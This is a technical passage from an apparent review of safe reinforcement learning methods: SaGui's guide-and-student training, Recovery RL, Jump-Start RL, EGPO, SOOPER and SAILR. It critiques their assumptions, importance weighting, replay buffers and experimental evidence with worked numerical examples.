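But this condition can't hold in the static and semi-dynamic tasks, because the first cost of 1 alone exceeds the discounted threshold. Data collection can still be safe on average if switches are rare or late. In the static task, if every episode has a switch and the guide incurs no further cost, the first cost must come at step 69 or later, when γ^t has fallen below 0.5.

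This difficulty is partly an effect of discounting. In plain unsafe steps, the formula becomes

average cost = probability of a switch × (1 + guide's average later cost).

If the student causes a switch in every episode, the guide is allowed an average of 4 more unsafe steps in the static task, 7 in the semi-dynamic task and 24 in the dynamic task. If the student causes a switch in only half of the episodes, the guide is allowed an average of 9 in the static task.

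#### Where the guide has practised

Whether the guide stays within this allowance depends on how well it handles the situations where it takes over. For this, Yang and colleagues rely on the guide's training, which keeps Q^c_G below d for states from its replay buffer and actions from its own policy.

This check covers the wrong states and actions. A guide that normally approaches hazards slowly has little practice at entering one at full speed, but an untrained student may hand over the robot in that state. The student also chooses the action at the switch. At the edge of a hazard, Q^c_G might be 0.4 if the robot brakes, as the guide would, and 3 if it accelerates, as the student just did. The bound depends on the value for accelerating, but the training condition covers the value for braking.

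The mismatch is probably only partial, because the guide may violate the constraint while it trains, so its early laboratory episodes include some fast and clumsy contacts with hazards. A designer could add more by starting some laboratory episodes inside a hazard, at speed. The transfer lemma applies to each state and action separately, so under its assumptions the designer can also measure Q^c_G in the laboratory at the points where students have caused a switch.

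More training can't prevent the first cost in an episode, because the guide takes over only after that cost occurs. Even if the average stays within d, 1,000 training episodes with one contact each add up to 1,000 contacts. Where a single contact is unacceptable, the guide has to take over when danger is predicted.

### Learning from steps the guide chose

Under both rules, the student's critics have to learn from stored steps that the guide chose. SAC-Lagrangian can do this in principle, but its estimates become less reliable the more the guide's and student's policies differ.

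Suppose the guide always brakes in state s′, while the student would accelerate. Updating the cost critic's estimate for the step that led to s′ requires an estimate of Q^c(s′, accelerate). No stored step shows what happens after accelerating there, so the network has to extrapolate. If the true value is 5 and the estimate is 0, the target for the earlier step is too low by 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Later updates pass the error on to still earlier steps, and no new observation corrects it because the guide never accelerates in s′.

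In severe cases, the estimates grow without limit. This can happen when an algorithm learns from another policy's data, uses function approximation (such as a neural network) and bootstraps, meaning that it updates one estimate from another. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove that a target network combined with a form of regularisation can restore convergence. A target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the estimates for the updates. The proofs cover linear function approximation. SaGui also uses target networks, but its critics are not linear.

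#### A student that only watches

In the static task, Yang and colleagues tested a variant called GuiSam, which collected all data with the guide. Data collection was safe, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy. In the workshop version, they write that the student's policy diverges and fails to finish the task well.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that this problem is general. It paired an active agent with a passive one that had the same architecture and learned from the same data but never acted. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less so for other actions. The passive agent never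 tries the actions it overrates, so it doesn't find out that they are bad.

A SaGui student that only watched its guide would have more difficulty learning than the passive agent did. The passive agent observed another agent pursuing the same reward, whereas SaGui's guide reaches the goal only by chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing the two policies improves both safety and final performance. The safety benefit is clear from the comparison with StuSam. Final performance improved only relative to GuiSam, because StuSam's final policy was about as good as SaGui's.

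#### Importance ratios

To reduce the effect of the mismatch, SaGui gives each stored step a weight called an importance ratio:

I(s, a) = π_S(a | s) / π_b(a | s), clipped to the range from 0.1 to 2.0.

If the student acted, the ratio is 1. (The workshop version mistakenly gives this value for the guide's steps.) If the guide acted, the ratio is the student's probability of choosing the action divided by the guide's. When the guide takes an action with probability 0.5 that the student would take with probability 0.02, the ratio is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the program raises it to the minimum of 0.1. When the guide's probability is 0.2 and the student's is 0.6, the ratio is 3, and the program lowers it to the maximum of 2.0.

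Without clipping, the weights make the guide's data resemble the student's choices. If the guide brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2, while the student brakes with probability 0.4 and accelerates with probability 0.6, the student-to-guide ratios are 0.5 for braking and 3 for accelerating. Out of 100 guide steps in this state, the 80 braking steps then have a total weight of 40 and the 20 accelerating steps a total weight of 60, which matches the student's probabilities. But a few steps with very large ratios could dominate a batch and make the updates erratic, so Yang and colleagues clip the ratio.

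Clipping introduces a bias. With a limit of 2, the accelerating steps have a total weight of only 40, so the weighted data represent a policy that accelerates half the time, which is between the guide's 20% and the student's 60%. The lower limit has a similar effect because it gives extra weight to actions the student would hardly ever take.

*IMPALA* (2018) describes the same bias for V-trace, a method that estimates state values from another policy's data. If V-trace limits the ratio to 2, it learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of 2π_b and π_S. In the example, the smaller values are 0.4 for braking and 0.4 for accelerating, so V-trace evaluates a policy that accelerates half the time. As the limit approaches zero, the learned value approaches that of the behaviour policy.

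*Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (2020) bounds the resulting error by 2/(1 − γ)² times the difference between the two policies. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 20,000, so a difference of 0.1 gives a bound of 2,000. If each cost is between 0 and 1, the discounted sum is at most 100, so the bound does not help choose the limits.

A softer weighting makes updates steadier but increases the bias further. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) analyses weights that blend the clipped ratio with 1. With an equal blend, the weights in the example are 0.75 and 1.5 instead of 0.5 and 2, and the method evaluates a policy that accelerates only a third of the time.

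#### What the ratio changes in SaGui

This bias affects SaGui's critics less than V-trace, because they estimate the value of each state-action pair. The target for "brake in state s" is correct no matter how often the guide brakes there, as long as the estimate for the next state is correct. If the critics stored every value separately in a table, the weights would not affect what they eventually learn. But in a neural network, improving one estimate can worsen another, and the weights determine which errors count most in training. Clipping therefore makes the network more accurate for the guide's typical actions, and less accurate for the student's, than the full ratio would.

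Even without clipping, the ratio would correct only for how often actions occur in a state, not for how often the states themselves occur. The program also calculates the ratio only once, when it stores the step, so an action that the student would have taken with probability 0.02 keeps its weight of 0.1 even if the student later takes it with probability 0.9. The replay buffers can hold a million steps, so outdated ratios can stay in use for a long time.

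The 2023 listing applies the ratio to all five updates, including the update of the safety weight β. This is questionable because the β update uses an action freshly drawn from the student, not the stored one. For example, the guide might brake beside a hazard where the student would almost certainly accelerate. The ratio for the stored braking step is 0.1, so this state barely raises β, even though the student is dangerous there. The workshop listing avoids this problem by leaving the ratio out of the updates of α and β.

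### Two replay buffers

Under control-switch, an unsafe student produces very little data. If it touches a hazard after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the guide takes the other 950 steps. Random batches from a single buffer would then be about 95% guide steps, which is close to the setting where GuiSam failed.

Yang and colleagues therefore draw 75% of each batch from the student's buffer and 25% from the guide's. In the dynamic task, a 256-step batch has 192 student steps and 64 guide steps. After ten such episodes, the buffers contain 500 student steps and 9,500 guide steps, so the program uses each student step 57 times as often as each guide step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, supports the general idea by describing a result that off-policy actor-critic methods need to mix some fresh data from the current policy with the stored data.

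Once the student is safe, the fixed proportions instead overrepresent the guide's data. The guide may take only 2% of the steps but still supply a quarter of every batch, mostly from old episodes. The driving method in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* also uses separate buffers, but ties the teacher's share of the batch to how often the teacher intervenes. That share falls as the student improves, so later updates use mostly data from ordinary driving.

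A fixed share of guide data in each batch helps by keeping the student training on states near hazards after it has stopped visiting them. It can also make β higher than the student's own behaviour warrants. Suppose the estimated cost-return is 2.0 in the student's states and 4.5 in the guide's, with a threshold of 2.5. Ignoring the importance ratios, a guide share of 25% gives a batch average of 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 4.5 ≈ 2.6, so β rises. With a guide share of 2%, the average would be 2.05 and β would fall. Because the strength of the pull towards the guide equals β, the guide's share affects how soon the student can depart from the guide.

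Yang and colleagues did not test the ratios and the buffers separately, so it is unclear whether SaGui needs both. The buffers may well matter more, since weighting cannot supply information about actions that the guide never takes.

### Recovery policies and jump-starts

Control-switch uses the guide both to rescue the robot and to explore. Two related methods each use a second policy for only one of these purposes.

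*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy for reward alone and a recovery policy for safety alone. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if that action is taken. If the estimate is above a limit, the recovery policy acts instead, and the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. The recovery policy and the critic are pretrained on recorded examples of violations, such as a robot driving into the nearest obstacle.

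Thananjeyan and colleagues' method achieved a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times as high as earlier methods in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. It performed much worse without the recorded violations. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. An early warning is therefore not enough if the recovery policy can't handle the situation, and the same applies to SaGui's guide when it takes over from the student.

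The two methods also record interventions differently. SaGui stores the guide's actual action with an importance ratio. Recovery RL's task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, so it learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded. But a policy trained this way has learned to act with the recovery policy available and may be unsafe without it, whereas SaGui's student is meant to become safe without the guide.

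Yang and colleagues object that a student with a recovery policy has to explore alone. A recovery policy tries only to reduce risk, so it contributes little beyond getting the robot out of danger. After a control-switch at step 100, SaGui's guide instead explores the arena for another 900 steps and may find the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues' procedure gives the objection some support, since they gave the task policy demonstrations in some environments where exploration was hard. However, Recovery RL returns control quickly, so the student can continue towards the goal and collect more of its own data. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally.

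*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a guide purely for exploration. The guide acts for the first h steps of each episode and the learner for the rest. At first, h is the full length of the episode. Unlike linear-decay, this schedule reduces h only when the guide and learner together reach a set level of performance. The learner therefore begins close to the goal and gradually takes over earlier parts of the task.

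The method helped most when there was little recorded data. In one simulated maze with 100,000 recorded steps, an existing algorithm scored 32.8 alone and 86.7 with the jump-start. With a million recorded steps, the scores were 92.8 and 91.1. A variant that chose h at random in each episode was often competitive, though it scored only 56.2 in the same maze with 100,000 recorded steps. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may come from starting the learner in good states, rather than from the order in which it meets them.

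In their theory, the guide must reach the states that the best policy would visit, no more than C times less often than that policy does, but it need not choose good actions. For a fixed accuracy in a tabular problem, the bound on the number of samples grows with C², so a guide that visits the important states ten times less often may require a hundred times as much data. SaGui's guide doesn't know the goal, so it can keep C small only by covering the arena widely. A guide that stood still would slow the learner until the schedule removed it.

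Jump-start learning has no cost constraint, and the guide does not take over again once the learner starts acting. Under control-switch, the student always acts first, so an unsafe student may never get to act in the distant parts of the arena. The two rules could be combined so that the guide leads for h steps, the student takes over, and the guide returns after the student's first cost. The guide's costs during the first h steps would then also count towards the budget. In the dynamic task, a guide that averages 10 unsafe steps per 1,000 would use about 3 of the permitted 25 by leading for 300 steps.

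## How the whole method compares with learning from scratch and pre-training

Most tests of SaGui's separate parts used the static task, which has a single hazard. Yang and colleagues also ran the complete method in all three navigation tasks, with control-switch and with linear-decay, and compared it with five other training procedures. Only SaGui with control-switch both collected its data safely and produced a safe, successful student in every task. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it is less clear which part accounts for the result and how small a violation the experiment could have detected.

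### The five competitors

Two baselines learned from scratch. One was SAC-Lagrangian, the algorithm that also trains SaGui's student, so any difference in their results comes from the guide and the methods SaGui uses with it. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017.

CPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policy collects. In each round, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost, then makes the change with the highest estimated return within the cost limit. Small changes make the estimates more reliable, but they also prevent CPO from fixing a dangerous policy in one round. An untrained policy with 70 unsafe steps per episode may need many rounds to get down to 25.

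Two more baselines were pre-trained versions of the same algorithms. They trained first with the displacement bonus instead of the target reward, then with the target reward in the target task. Yang and colleagues had rejected this kind of fine-tuning when they designed SaGui, so comparing SaGui with these two agents tests their decision to train a separate student.

The fifth was Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), a method for automated driving that Peng and colleagues introduced in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. EGPO pairs the learner with a guardian, made up of an expert policy and a switch function that decides when the expert intervenes. The learner could learn to drive dangerously so that the expert takes over and drives for it. EGPO uses constrained optimisation to prevent this, and trains the learner on the expert's partial demonstrations with offline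 reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues altered EGPO to fit their problem. They replaced its limit on how often the expert intervenes with the limit on the cost-return. Once the student started to act unsafely, the expert could keep control until the end of the episode. This version resembles control-switch, except that the expert already knows how to do the task, so Yang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

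### Results for data collection and for the student

Yang and colleagues trained each method ten times in each task, using different random seeds. Training lasted 50 epochs in the static task, 100 in the semi-dynamic task and 150 in the dynamic task. They recorded the cost and return of the behaviour policy during training. After every epoch, they let the student act alone in 100 test episodes.

| Method | Safety while collecting data | Policy acting alone |
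|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian or CPO from scratch | unsafe at first; never safe in the dynamic task | eventually safe in the two easier tasks |
| Pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian | no benefit from the safe start | no clear improvement, sometimes worse |
| Pre-trained CPO | no benefit from the safe start | much better in the static task only |
| EGPO | safe throughout | not safe at the end |
| SaGui, linear-decay | unsafe in the two harder tasks | weaker than with control-switch, especially in the two harder tasks |
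| SaGui, control-switch | safe throughout | safe, with a high return, in all three tasks |

The dynamic task provides the strongest evidence for SaGui. In the two easier tasks, SAC-Lagrangian eventually became safe without a guide, so the guide improved safety mainly by preventing early violations. In the dynamic task, SAC-Lagrangian never became safe within the training period, but SaGui's student, trained with the same algorithm and the guide's help, did.

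EGPO's behaviour policy had a high return from the start because its expert could already do the task. SaGui quickly reached a similar return without a task expert. EGPO's data collection was safe throughout, but its student was unsafe when it acted alone. A policy that is good at rescuing the student can keep the average cost low during training while the student is still dangerous, so safe training is not enough reason to remove that policy.

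#### Why pre-training did not help

Pre-training gave the agents experience of the dangers but did not make them safer in the target task. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the change of reward. They found that pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian, which also kept its old reward critic, most clearly struggled to adapt.

That critic had learned to predict displacement. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to driving fast across the arena and 1 to stopping at the goal, while the correct values under the new reward are 1 and 5. The actor will favour fast driving until enough new data have corrected the critic. Any change in behaviour during this period can also take the robot into situations where its cost estimates are poor.

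A fairer comparison would keep the pre-trained policy and cost critic but start with a new reward critic. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results are evidence against only one form of fine-tuning. Pre-trained CPO improved in the static task, which also suggests that the outcome depends on the algorithm. CPO's small policy changes may have preserved more of the cautious starting behaviour, although this didn't help in the harder tasks.

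#### Why EGPO's student was unsafe

Yang and colleagues say that EGPO's student failed because it learned only from the expert's demonstrations, with nothing pulling it towards the guide. This is plausible, but EGPO differs from SaGui in several other ways.

The students that learned only from the actions of SaGui's guide were pulled toward the guide's policy and still failed to learn a safe optimal policy, so EGPO's student may simply have had too little experience of its own actions. The change to EGPO may also have contributed, because the original limit on interventions encouraged the student to act without the expert.

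A cleaner test would be to run SaGui with control-switch and both replay buffers but with the strength of the pull set to zero. If that student also remained unsafe, the difference would be due to the pull.

### What the plots can resolve

Yang and colleagues publish the results as curves, without a table of values. They define the safety jump-start and time to safety but give no figures for either. The labels on the axes at least show the scale of the results. The values below the first row are readings of these labels, not measurements of individual methods:

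| | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| Highest labelled cost, data collection | 300 | 80 | 80 |
| Highest labelled cost, student alone | 150 | 125 | 80 |
| Highest labelled return, data collection | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Last labelled training step | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 4 million |

In the plot for the static task, the threshold is one sixtieth of the highest labelled cost. A method with 10 unsafe steps per episode would have twice the threshold cost, but its curve would be only another sixtieth higher. The plot can show that SaGui avoided the large early violations of other methods, but it is too coarse to rule out small ones. The plot of the component tests in the same task has cost labels only up to 40, so it is better evidence that SaGui stayed within the threshold.

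In the dynamic task, the labels on the cost axis start at 20. This suggests that no method's average cost came close to zero, and that even SaGui's robot kept touching obstacles, though its average cost stayed within the limit.

#### Discounted and undiscounted costs

The theory limits a discounted cost-return, but the plots apparently show undiscounted totals per episode. The experiment therefore tests a different quantity from the one in the transfer theorem.

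The two quantities can differ considerably. Suppose a robot in the dynamic task drives safely for 900 steps and then stays in a hazard for the last 100. Its plain cost is 100, four times the threshold of 25. Its cost discounted from the start of the episode is less than 0.01, far below the converted threshold of 2.5. A robot with only 20 unsafe steps, all at the start, has a plain cost within the threshold but a discounted cost of about 18.

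The plain total is the better measure of physical damage, since a collision does as much harm late in an episode as early. But a curve below the dashed line doesn't confirm that the policy met the discounted limit.

#### Averages over ten runs

The solid curves are averages over ten runs, and the shaded areas show one standard deviation. The average cost can be below the threshold even when one run is unsafe, which matters to someone who trains a single real robot and could get that run. For example, if nine runs have a cost of 20 and the tenth has a cost of 60, the average is 24, which is below the dynamic task's threshold of 25.

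Even if ten independent runs were all safe, they would rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, because at that rate all ten would still be safe about 5% of the time. Showing that failures are rare would take many more seeds, and a plot of the worst run would be more informative than the standard deviation.

#### Testing a student that may be unsafe

The tests of the student acting alone are harmless in a simulator, but SaGui's rules would not allow them on a real machine, because they begin after the first epoch, when the student may still be dangerous, and no guide is there to take over. In the dynamic task, the tests total 15,000 episodes. The labelled training period of 4 million steps equals 4,000 full-length episodes, so the tests involve several times as much driving as the training.

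An engineer would need another way to decide when the student can do without its guide. Under control-switch, the student acts alone until the first cost, so the share of episodes with a switch is also the share in which the student alone would incur any cost. An episode has at most 1,000 unsafe steps. If switches occur in 2.5% of episodes, the student's average cost is therefore at most

0.025 × 1,000 = 25,

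which meets the dynamic task's threshold even in the worst case. The corresponding limits are 0.5% in the static task and 0.8% in the semi-dynamic task.

This check is very strict. A student that makes one brief contact in every episode would fail it, even if its average cost were well below the threshold. The engineer must also freeze the student while collecting enough episodes to estimate the switch rate. However, the check requires no unsupervised driving.

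### Was the comparison fair?

Some of the conditions favoured SaGui's competitors. The pre-trained agents and EGPO had the same observations in the source task as in the target task, including the goal readings, while SaGui's guide never received goal readings. EGPO also had an expert trained on the target task. Such an expert would not exist in the situation SaGui is meant for, because training it would require a reward that is not yet known.

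The benefit of the goal readings is less obvious for the pre-trained agents. During pre-training, the goal had no connection with the reward, so a network could learn to ignore the readings or respond to them arbitrarily. Including them kept the input format the same, but the agents still had to learn what they meant in the target task.

The comparison may also have favoured SaGui because Yang and colleagues ran the baselines with the default settings of OpenAI's public code, which may not have suited these tasks. But SaGui's own additional settings, such as the clipping limits and the proportions of the replay buffers, were the same in all three tasks, so its success did not depend on tuning them for each one.

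The experiments also omit a comparison with SPACE, a method by Tsung-Yen Yang, Rosca and colleagues that uses an existing, possibly imperfect policy to speed up constrained learning. SPACE requires both policies to have the same states, and in the thesis, Yang sees no clear way to adapt it when they differ. But the experiments already gave other competitors a source task with the same observations as the target task, and the same change would have made a comparison with SPACE possible.

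### Counting the guide's training

The plots leave out the guide's training, and this omission gives SaGui an advantage in speed over the agents that learn from scratch. It matters less in the comparison with the pre-trained agents and EGPO, because the plots leave out their earlier training too.

How many tasks a guide must serve before its training pays off depends on how many steps that training takes. Yang and colleagues don't report the number, but Yang's thesis gives enough detail to estimate it for a CEM guide, the kind trained to cover the arena, in a similar navigation task. Training lasted 500 epochs with episodes of 500 steps. If each epoch had 20 episodes, the total was

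500 × 20 × 500 = 5 million steps.

That is more than the 4 million labelled steps used for target training in SaGui's dynamic task. A displacement guide may need more or fewer steps because a different algorithm trains it.

Let G be the number of steps for the guide, S the number a student needs with its help, and F the number an agent needs from scratch. For n target tasks, the guide saves steps overall if

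G/n + S < F, or equivalently n > G/(F − S).

Suppose a student needs 1 million steps and an agent learning from scratch needs 3 million. With a guide that took 5 million steps to train, the average total per task is:

| Number of target tasks | Guide's share per task | Total with guide | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 3 million |
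| 3 | 1.67 million | 2.67 million | 3 million |
| 10 | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 3 million |

From the third task onwards, the guide has saved students at least as many steps in total as its training took. If it saved each student only 250,000 steps, this would take 20 tasks.

This calculation assumes that every step costs the same, which is rarely true. If one step on a real robot costs as much as ten in a simulator, 5 million simulated steps cost as much as 500,000 real ones. The guide then recovers its cost with the first task in the table, even without counting the damage it prevents. But if the laboratory uses physical robots, its steps may be nearly as expensive as those in the target task.

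The comparison does not test whether one guide can serve several tasks. Goals move between episodes in the semi-dynamic and dynamic tasks, but the student's job is always to reach the goal. A stronger test would use one guide for students rewarded for different tasks, such as reaching a goal, pushing a box and patrolling a route. The dangers would have to stay the same, because the guide's safety does not carry over to new dangers.

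### A later test with other guides

Yang's comparison of guides in PointGoal and CarButton also tested SaGui further, and the student with the CEM guide did well. However, the costs come from the behaviour policy, while the returns come from the student acting alone in 100 test episodes per epoch, so the results don't show whether the student alone was safe. This matters because a student can be unsafe even when data collection is safe, as EGPO's was in the earlier comparison.

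The test extends SaGui to new tasks and a better guide, but it isn't an independent replication, since Yang is the first author of both studies. Its "real" environment is also another simulation with the same physics and dangers, which was the main limitation of the original comparison. These experiments therefore test whether a student can learn a new task safely when the laboratory has reproduced the dangers correctly.

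## Handing over control before a cost occurs

SaGui's control-switch rule changes policies only after the first cost occurs. To prevent that cost, a program has to predict an action's consequences and switch policies before the robot moves.

### An alarm trained in a small grid

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) present a simple version of this idea in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. Their agent first spent 4,000 episodes in a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm. They labelled the states that were followed by a collision within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise such states from the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle were facing.

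The agent then moved to larger grids with new goals. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, a hand-written safe policy took over and either waited for the obstacle to pass or stepped out of its path. The learner regained control once the classifier stopped flagging the state.

With the alarm, the share of training episodes that ended in a collision in three 15 × 15 grids fell from 13–29% to 3–6% with one standard learning algorithm, and from 9–17% to 1–3% with another. In the hardest case, about 124 of 2,000 episodes still ended in a collision, compared with 574 without the alarm. The classifier was right about 92% of the time, and Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on it alone in highly sensitive fields such as medicine.

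The alarm is also binary. It doesn't estimate future cost, so it can't be used to check whether a risk fits within a budget.

### A running total of cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that does use a budget. It starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data. This prior policy has roughly the same role as SaGui's guide. SOOPER trains a second policy, the learner, to improve on the prior policy in the real environment.

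Before each step, the learner proposes an action a_t, and SOOPER calculates

Φ_t = C_t + γ^t Q̂^c(s_t, a_t).

C_t is the discounted cost incurred so far. Q̂^c is a pessimistic forecast of the cost-return if the robot takes the proposed action and the prior policy acts from then on. If Φ_t is below the safety threshold d, the robot takes the learner's action. Otherwise the prior policy acts, and in the proof it keeps control until the episode ends, although the printed algorithm doesn't include this condition.

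Apart from the pessimism, the second term is the quantity that determines an episode's cost under control-switch. SOOPER checks the term before the robot moves.

Suppose d = 3 and the episode is short enough to ignore discounting. The learner's policy would cut across the corner of a small hazard at step 2 and drive through a narrow gap beside a larger hazard at step 5.

| Step | Cost so far | Forecast cost | Allowance for uncertainty | Total | Who acts | Cost of the step |
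|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | learner | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | learner | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | learner | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | learner | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | prior policy | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | – | – | – | prior policy | 0 |

Control-switch would have taken control from the student after step 2, with two-thirds of the budget unused. It would also have reacted too late if the large hazard had come first. If entering that hazard led to an average of six unsafe steps, control-switch would still let the student enter it, while SOOPER would block the action because six exceeds the budget of three.

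With discounting, a handover rule can miss hazards late in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, γ^t is below 0.025 after about 370 steps, so even the highest possible cost-return of 100 adds less than 2.5 to the total. If the discounted threshold is 2.5, as in SaGui's dynamic task, a learner with no earlier costs could then drive into a hazard without a handover, unless the allowance for uncertainty triggered one. The discounted constraint permits this, so a designer who cares equally about every contact needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

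### Allowing for errors in the forecast

The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment. SOOPER trains several neural networks on the recorded steps to predict the next state, the reward and the cost. It uses the average of their outputs as the prediction and the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty, u(s, a). The spread tends to be small for situations that resemble the recorded data and larger for unfamiliar ones.

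Ideally, the forecast would use the most costly dynamics that are still consistent with the data, but searching through all of them is impractical. SOOPER instead simulates the prior policy with the average prediction and adds a penalty at every simulated step:

Q̂^c(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^k ( c(s_k, a_k) + λ u(s_k, a_k) ) ].

Wendl and colleagues prove that this is at least as high as the worst-case forecast if λ is large enough. If costs are at most 1 (and a constant from the theory of the model is too), a sufficient value is

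λ = γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × b/σ,

where m is the number of values in a state, σ is the standard deviation of the random disturbances, and b is the number of units of u by which the prediction may be wrong.

With γ = 0.99, m = 36, b = 1 and σ = 0.1, this value of λ is about 6,930. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at the first step would then add almost 7 to the forecast, well above a threshold of 2.5, so the learner would rarely get to act. An engineer will usually have to choose a smaller λ, which the proof may not cover. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, raising it made the method satisfy the constraint more reliably and reduced performance only slightly.

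### Planning with an early end

SOOPER trains the learner on episodes simulated in the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no damage. An episode ends as soon as Φ_t reaches d, the point where the prior policy would take over on the real machine. The learner then receives a final reward, a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that state onward.

Suppose the learner earns a reward of 3 on a direct route before the prior policy takes over, and the prior policy would earn another 4 by a slow detour. The direct route is then worth 7, so if the learner finds a route around the hazard that earns 9 without a handover, it will prefer that one. The learner can therefore improve on the prior policy without a separate penalty on cost, so SOOPER can use ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no equivalent of SaGui's safety weight β.

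In the pole task and a car-racing task, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a variant that doesn't end the simulated episodes. With SOOPER, costs fell during training and handovers became rarer. The variant's costs stayed high because the learner received no signal that its plans would trigger a handover.

However, the final reward doesn't penalize the handover itself. If no safe route in the example is worth more than 7, the learner gains nothing by ceasing to rely on the prior policy. SOOPER's guarantees and test results therefore apply to the learner and prior policy together. SaGui instead aims to train a student that is safe without its guide.

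The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because pessimism may at first rule out the best policy, as it did with the narrow gap in the trace. If data from nearby reduce the allowance there from 0.8 to 0.3, the total falls from 3.3 to 2.8 and the learner may drive through. ActSafe does this exploration without a reward before it learns the task, whereas SOOPER explores while learning the task and can perform well earlier. In the pole task, a small bonus led to too little exploration and a large one reduced the return.

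### What the safety theorem promises

Wendl and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost-return within d in every training episode. The theorem's assumptions differ in how easily an engineer could check them:

| Assumption | Can an engineer check it? |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent, Gaussian and simply add to the next state | partly, by repeating the same movement |
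| Dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually, at rates with known limits | yes, and it fails wherever cost jumps from 0 to 1 |
| The dynamics belong to a known class of functions and have limited complexity | hardly |
| The true dynamics lie within the model's error band for every state and action | only where there are data |
| The prior policy is safe under all dynamics considered plausible at the start | only with a trustworthy limit on the simulator's error |

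The second assumption fails in Safety Gym, where a robot incurs the full cost the moment it crosses the edge of a hazard. This failure matters less for safety, because the limits on these rates appear only in the later result on performance. SOOPER may also tolerate non-Gaussian noise. When Wendl and colleagues added uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, it stayed within the constraint.

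The last two assumptions matter most for safety and are the hardest to verify. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the small spread in their predictions would then wrongly suggest certainty. The prior policy must also be safe in the real environment the first time it runs there.

In the proof, the prior policy can finish within the budget from the start, and the learner may act only if the prior policy could still do so afterwards. The robot should therefore always have a way to finish within the budget.

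But the argument has a gap when chance decides how an action turns out. Suppose d = 3 and the prior policy would incur no cost if it acted from the start. The learner proposes a fast turn. Half the time the robot skids, and the prior policy then can't avoid a cost of 5. Otherwise, the prior policy could finish without any cost. The forecast is 2.5, so the learner may turn. After a skid, the prior policy takes over and the episode costs 5. After a clean turn, nothing has been spent, so the learner may take another action with a certain cost of 2.9. The average is

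0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.9 = 3.95,

which exceeds the threshold even though the forecasts were perfect. The proof averages the cost of a handover over good and bad outcomes, but handovers happen mainly after bad ones.

The excess is small if each step has a nearly certain outcome. An algorithm could also prevent it by subtracting from the learner's budget the amount by which each action raises the forecast, whatever happens afterwards. The turn would then use 2.5 of the 3 units, leaving too little for the second action, and the average cost would be 2.5.

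#### How quickly the learner improves

A second theorem concerns regret, the total return that SOOPER loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. Up to constant factors, the regret is at most

Γ^{7/2} √N,

where Γ measures how much the recorded steps can reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the bound tenfold, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. In fact Γ grows with the amount of data. The bound on the average loss shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^{1/7}, which requires very regular dynamics.

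The theorem also doesn't apply when the best policy uses its entire cost budget, which is the case where SaGui's pull towards the guide persists. It requires the best policy to leave some margin when the prior policy takes over from it, and the bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest such margin.

Finally, from every state, the prior policy's cost-return must be no higher than the best policy's. If it isn't, SOOPER can still converge, but only to the best policy among those from which the prior policy can safely take over.

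### Comparing an action with the fallback

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an earlier method that uses how much an action raises the forecast, Q^c. Its setting is stricter than SaGui's in that an unsafe state ends the useful part of an episode, as when a walking robot falls. Q^c is therefore a discounted probability of failure.

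SAILR hands control to a backup policy μ if

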